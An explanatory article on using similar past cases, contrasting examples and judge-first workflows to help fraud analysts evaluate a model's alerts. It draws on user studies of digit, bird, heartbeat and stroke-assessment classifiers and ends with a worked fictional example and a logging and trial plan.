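*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* compared two ways of choosing three training images from the predicted class. Its 98 participants, all native English speakers, judged whether a network had correctly classified digits in Kannada, a script from southern India. The network had misclassified half of the 36 digits.

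One group saw the nearest neighbours, and the other saw images close to a prototype of the predicted class. The prototype is the median of each pixel over the class's training images. The program compares images with the prototype only in the regions that most affect the network's output.

| | Nearest neighbours | Feature-guided neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of misread digits (5 = certainly correct) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
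| Rating of correctly read digits | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Right judgements | 65% | 70% |
| Seconds per digit | 15.7 | 12.9 |

The feature-guided images made people doubt the classifier's errors more, but not its correct readings. This is probably because the nearest neighbours of a misread digit are the least typical members of the wrong class, which make the mistake look reasonable, while typical members show the mismatch.

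However, the ranking formula measures only the distance from each training image to the prototype. If the program ranks a whole class this way, every digit the network classifies as a 4 gets the same three images. These show a typical 4 rather than past cases similar to the current one. Fraud also has no standard form, so the median of all frauds would mix stolen cards with invoice scams. A bank could still show a typical example of each known scheme beside the nearest neighbours.

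### Showing the alternatives

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, tried taking one image from each of the five most probable classes instead of five from the predicted class. Sixty people judged whether a classifier had named birds correctly, and about half of the names they judged were wrong.

| | Five images from the predicted class | One image from each of five classes |
|---|---|---|
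| Correct names accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Wrong names rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| Accuracy in the experiment | 54.6% | 64.6% |

Seeing similar species made people doubt the classifier more, whether it was right or wrong. The classifier is right on 88.6% of ordinary test images. If people behaved the same way on those images, showing them similar species would lower their accuracy from 83% to 76%. Showing similar species helps only when the classifier is right less than about 71% of the time.

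Fraud alerts can easily meet that condition. If one alert in ten were genuine and analysts behaved like these participants, the second display would lead them to reject 243 more false alarms per 1,000 alerts and miss 11 more frauds. That is worthwhile if a missed fraud costs less than about 22 times as much as an accepted false alarm. A bank would need to repeat the calculation with its own figures.

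A fraud model has only two classes, so the nearest equivalent is to show the closest cases with each outcome, though people may not like this. In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson asked 89 people to rate explanations of whether a drinker was over the legal limit. Each explanation showed the most similar past drinker, either alone, with a table of similarities and differences, with the same comparison in words, or beside the most similar drinker with the opposite outcome.

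Adding the opposite case produced the lowest ratings for quality, convincingness and trust, 0.3 to 0.4 points below the table's on a five-point scale. But about half of the predictions were wrong, so less trust may have been sensible. The study also did not measure people's decisions. A bank that chooses its design by analysts' ratings could remove the case most likely to reveal a mistake.

*AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) selects contrasting cases by estimated training influence as well as similarity. It sorts the most influential training cases into four groups.

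| Estimated effect on the prediction | Same label as the prediction | Different label |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthens it | Support | Support by contrast |
| Weakens it | Oppose by contrast | Oppose |

From each group, the program picks a few cases that are influential, close to the query and different from each other. In one example, a network mistook a fish for a dog. The supporting pictures of dogs and the opposing pictures of fish all contained people, which suggested that the network treated people as a sign of a dog. Nematov and colleagues then found other misclassified fish in pictures with people. Editing the person out of the picture would have tested the idea more directly.

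AIDE shows only the two supporting groups for a prediction the user believes is correct, and the "support" and "oppose" groups for an ambiguous one. An analyst with a new alert doesn't yet know whether it is correct, so the ambiguous setting is the safer default.

In a survey of 33 volunteers, all said that contrast helped them understand the predictions. When the prediction was wrong, 81% of the more experienced participants found the explanation clear, compared with about two-thirds of the others. The survey did not compare this display with any other. A display of four groups based on uncertain influence estimates probably suits a developer investigating a known error better than an analyst with a queue of alerts.

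### Showing the spread and letting people experiment

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes a screen for classifying heartbeats into four types. It shows how many of the 50 nearest training heartbeats belong to each type. A row of dots represents these heartbeats in order of similarity, and the user can select any section of the row to see its heartbeats drawn on top of each other. If their shapes are similar, the lines almost coincide. In one version, the user can also stretch, compress, amplify or dampen the new heartbeat and see how its neighbours change.

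Eleven physicians and three medical students tried both versions and a display that highlighted the important parts of the heartbeat. Each display came with eight correct predictions and four wrong ones.

| | Highlighted parts | Neighbours | Neighbours and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with correct predictions | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Agreed with wrong predictions | 73% | 48% | 50% |

Participants accepted far fewer wrong predictions when they saw neighbours. Often they wanted more information about the patient and did not reject the prediction outright. A fraud screen should therefore offer a third option besides blocking and releasing a payment, such as holding it while someone rings the customer.

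The comparison is imperfect because the neighbour displays showed the most common type among the 50 neighbours as the prediction, while the other display showed the network's own prediction. The percentages are also imprecise because there were only 14 participants.

The editor did not reduce agreement with wrong predictions any further, but ten participants used it to test an idea about the model. One suspected that the model had classified a heartbeat as abnormal because it was narrow, so they stretched the heartbeat and saw the neighbours become more normal. The medical students often couldn't think of anything to test. A bank could offer a few ready-made changes to a transaction, such as a different hour or a familiar receiving account.

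One type of heartbeat made up only 2.7% of the training data, too few examples to supply 50 good neighbours. Participants found the poor matches confusing but did not consider that the model had been trained on few such heartbeats. Frauds are usually even rarer, so the screen has to show when there is no close case.

*Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI* (Lee, Ng and colleagues, 2024) used neighbours to introduce therapists to a model that assessed how well stroke patients raised a cup to their mouths. Sixteen therapists assessed videos before and after seeing the model's output and an explanation of the important features. In one of two conditions, they could also explore similar patients and see whether the model had been right about them and how far therapists had agreed.

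The therapists made the right decision 89.6% of the time with neighbours and 88.9% without, a difference of about one decision per condition. The paper's text gives the gain as 2.7%, but its table shows 0.7 points. When the model was wrong, seeing its output lowered their F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 7 points with neighbours and 11 without. But they had scored higher in the neighbour condition before seeing any output, so the cases there may have been easier. Assessments took 45 seconds instead of 60. The study is weak evidence that neighbours help, though a fraud screen could usefully include a similar note on how far experts agreed.

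### What each row needs

The screen should show each case's recorded outcome and the model's prediction in separate columns, so that the analyst can spot earlier false alarms. The prediction should come from the current model, and cases in that model's training set should be marked. The screen should also show the source of each recorded outcome.

The screen should show the actual distance beside the normalised weight, since the weight can be large even when every case is far away. Suresh and colleagues showed only the order of the neighbours, because a distance inside a network means nothing to a physician. Showing the usual distance for comparison solves this problem. From "0.10, where the usual distance to the nearest case is 0.09", the analyst can see that the match is about as close as most.

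The screen should always show the closest case with the opposite outcome and the closest case that the model treated differently, even if neither is among the top five. It should also show each case's date and the number of cases searched. If only three cases match, the analyst needs to know whether the search covered 500 cases, which may be too few to find more matches, or 40,000, which suggests that the transfer is unusual.

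If no case is within the distance limit, a notice should replace the table: "None of the 41,200 cases searched is within the limit of 0.25. The nearest is 0.41 away." Analysts could still open the distant cases, but the program should not calculate a vote from them.

Microsoft advises designers to start with a small, varied set of examples and let users open more. It also warns against judging similarity by criteria that mean nothing to the user. For the fraud screen, this suggests showing three to five cases in detail, a count of outcomes across a larger set of cases, and a short list of the features on which each detailed case differs from the new transfer.

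### Should the analyst judge first?

An analyst who sees a score of 0.87 first may look only for reasons to agree. In the heartbeat study, seven of the 14 participants initially leaned towards the right answer, then saw a wrong prediction on the display without neighbours and persuaded themselves to accept it.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that people rarely think through each recommendation and instead develop general habits about when to follow the program. They tested designs that force people to think, for example by asking for a decision before showing the recommendation. These designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people gave the most effective ones the lowest ratings. People already inclined to reason carefully benefited most, according to *Communications of the ACM*.

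*Judge first, then ask*, an online training module, describes a March 2026 reanalysis of ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions. On all ten datasets, results were better when the person and the model answered independently and reconciled only their disagreements than when the person accepted or rejected the model's recommendation. The module suggests getting a third opinion on disagreements, but a bank may not have time for that while a payment is waiting.

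Other evidence is less favourable. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, ran three experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI model was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, participants saw its answer only if it contradicted their first decision. They followed it less often than people who saw it from the start, including when it was right, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Letting people request the advice did not improve accuracy either.

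When a model is this accurate, ignoring its advice is usually a mistake. Having analysts judge each alert first is more promising at a bank where most alerts are false alarms, but the bank should check that its analysts don't start to dismiss genuine frauds.

The analyst can also infer the model's prediction from the alert itself. INSEAD Knowledge describes an experiment in which a program either showed chess players the best move at critical moments or only indicated that the moment was important. A fraud alert does some of both, since it draws attention to a transfer and implies that the transfer is fraud. Hiding the score therefore doesn't make the analyst's first judgement independent of the model. The bank could mix some unflagged transfers into the queue without marking them, which would also help it find frauds the model had missed.

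A practical compromise is to show the transfer and the customer's history first, and have the analyst click "block", "release" or "unsure" before the score and the neighbours appear. This takes a few seconds and leaves a record of whether the score and neighbours changed the analyst's mind.

### From the raw table to the final wording

The original fraud screen showed five past transfers. Four were frauds, and together they carried 81% of the weight. Suppose the bank adds the distances, the source of each outcome and the model's current scores. The figures are fictional, and the model flags any transfer that scores above 0.5.

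| Past transfer | Distance | Weight | Outcome and source | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.100 | 0.31 | Fraud, customer confirmed | 0.93 |
| B | 0.129 | 0.24 | Fraud, customer confirmed | 0.95 |
| C | 0.163 | 0.19 | Legitimate, customer confirmed | 0.84 |
| D | 0.207 | 0.15 | Fraud, customer not reached | 0.78 |
| E | 0.282 | 0.11 | Fraud, customer confirmed | 0.71 |

A and B went to the same receiving account on the same night, so the program combines them into one event. It removes E, which is beyond the cut-off of 0.25. The bank chose that cut-off because 95% of past transfers have a neighbour within that distance. The program then recalculates the weights from the inverse distances. It also adds F, the closest transfer that the model did not flag.

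| Past event | Age | Outcome and source | Model's score | Distance | Share of vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and one similar transfer | 3 months | Fraud, customer confirmed | 0.93 | 0.100 | 0.48 |
| C | 5 months | Legitimate, customer confirmed | 0.84 | 0.163 | 0.29 |
| D | 14 months | Fraud, customer not reached | 0.78 | 0.207 | 0.23 |
| F | 2 months | Legitimate, customer confirmed | 0.12 | 0.310 | None (not close) |

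The fraud share falls from 81% to 71%, and less than half of the vote now comes from a confirmed fraud. C is a false alarm, so the model has already made a mistake on a transfer much like this one. The evidence supports this sentence:

"Among 41,200 investigated transfers, we found three close events: one confirmed fraud, one suspected fraud, and one legitimate payment that the model also flagged."

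That is a good reason to hold the payment and ring the customer, but the screen should not present the 71% as a probability of fraud.

The screen could include a second sentence, "The model learned to flag this transfer largely from similar past transfers," if a removal test supported it. The test in the earlier fictional example supports this sentence, but not a claim that the model learned this from the cases on the screen.

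A third sentence, "The model's score is high mainly because the customer had never paid this account before," would need support from a feature test. The earlier fictional test supports it as a statement about the model, but not about what causes fraud.

The program can quickly run feature tests for every alert and add the results automatically. Removal tests require retraining, so the second sentence, which depends on them, should normally be left off the screen.

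### What to log

The bank can test whether the display helps by randomly assigning each alert to a screen with neighbours or an otherwise identical screen without them. Analysts may apply what they learn from the neighbours to alerts shown without them, which would make the display look less useful than it is. Assigning whole teams to one screen or the other avoids this but requires many teams.

For each alert, the program should record:

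- the assigned screen, the versions of the model and the case base, and the cases shown, with their distances
- the analyst's first judgement, final decision and time taken
- any extra cases the analyst opened and any features they changed
- the eventual outcome, its source and its date

The bank can use these records to calculate, for each screen, how often analysts followed correct predictions and how often they followed wrong ones. Lee and colleagues divided their therapists' decisions in the same way. The bank needs both rates as well as overall accuracy, because a display could raise accuracy by helping analysts dismiss false alarms even if it also led them to miss more frauds.

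Suppose analysts wrongly accept 40% of false alarms without neighbours, and the bank wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 35%. It needs about 1,470 false alarms per group, or 1,630 alerts if one in ten is genuine. Each group would contain about 160 frauds. If analysts normally catch 90% of them, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. The bank could therefore find that neighbours help analysts reject false alarms and still miss a five-point fall in the share of frauds caught. To rule out such a fall, it would need a longer trial.

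Outcomes are missing for most alerts that analysts dismiss. The bank can investigate a random tenth of these alerts in each group and count each fraud it finds as ten. The investigators should not see the neighbours or know which screen the analyst used, because the display could then influence the outcomes used to judge it. Those outcomes also enter the case base, where a mistake that the neighbours encouraged could reappear as evidence for later alerts.

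The bank can test whether the neighbours inform analysts or only persuade them by using closed alerts with known outcomes. It can show some analysts the real neighbours and others randomly chosen past cases. If both groups judge the alerts equally accurately, the real neighbours help no more than random cases.

After the trial, the bank can keep showing a small share of alerts without neighbours, since the display may become more or less useful as fraudsters and analysts adapt. It should also track how often the screen reports no close case. A sudden rise may be the first sign of a new kind of fraud or a fault in the data.
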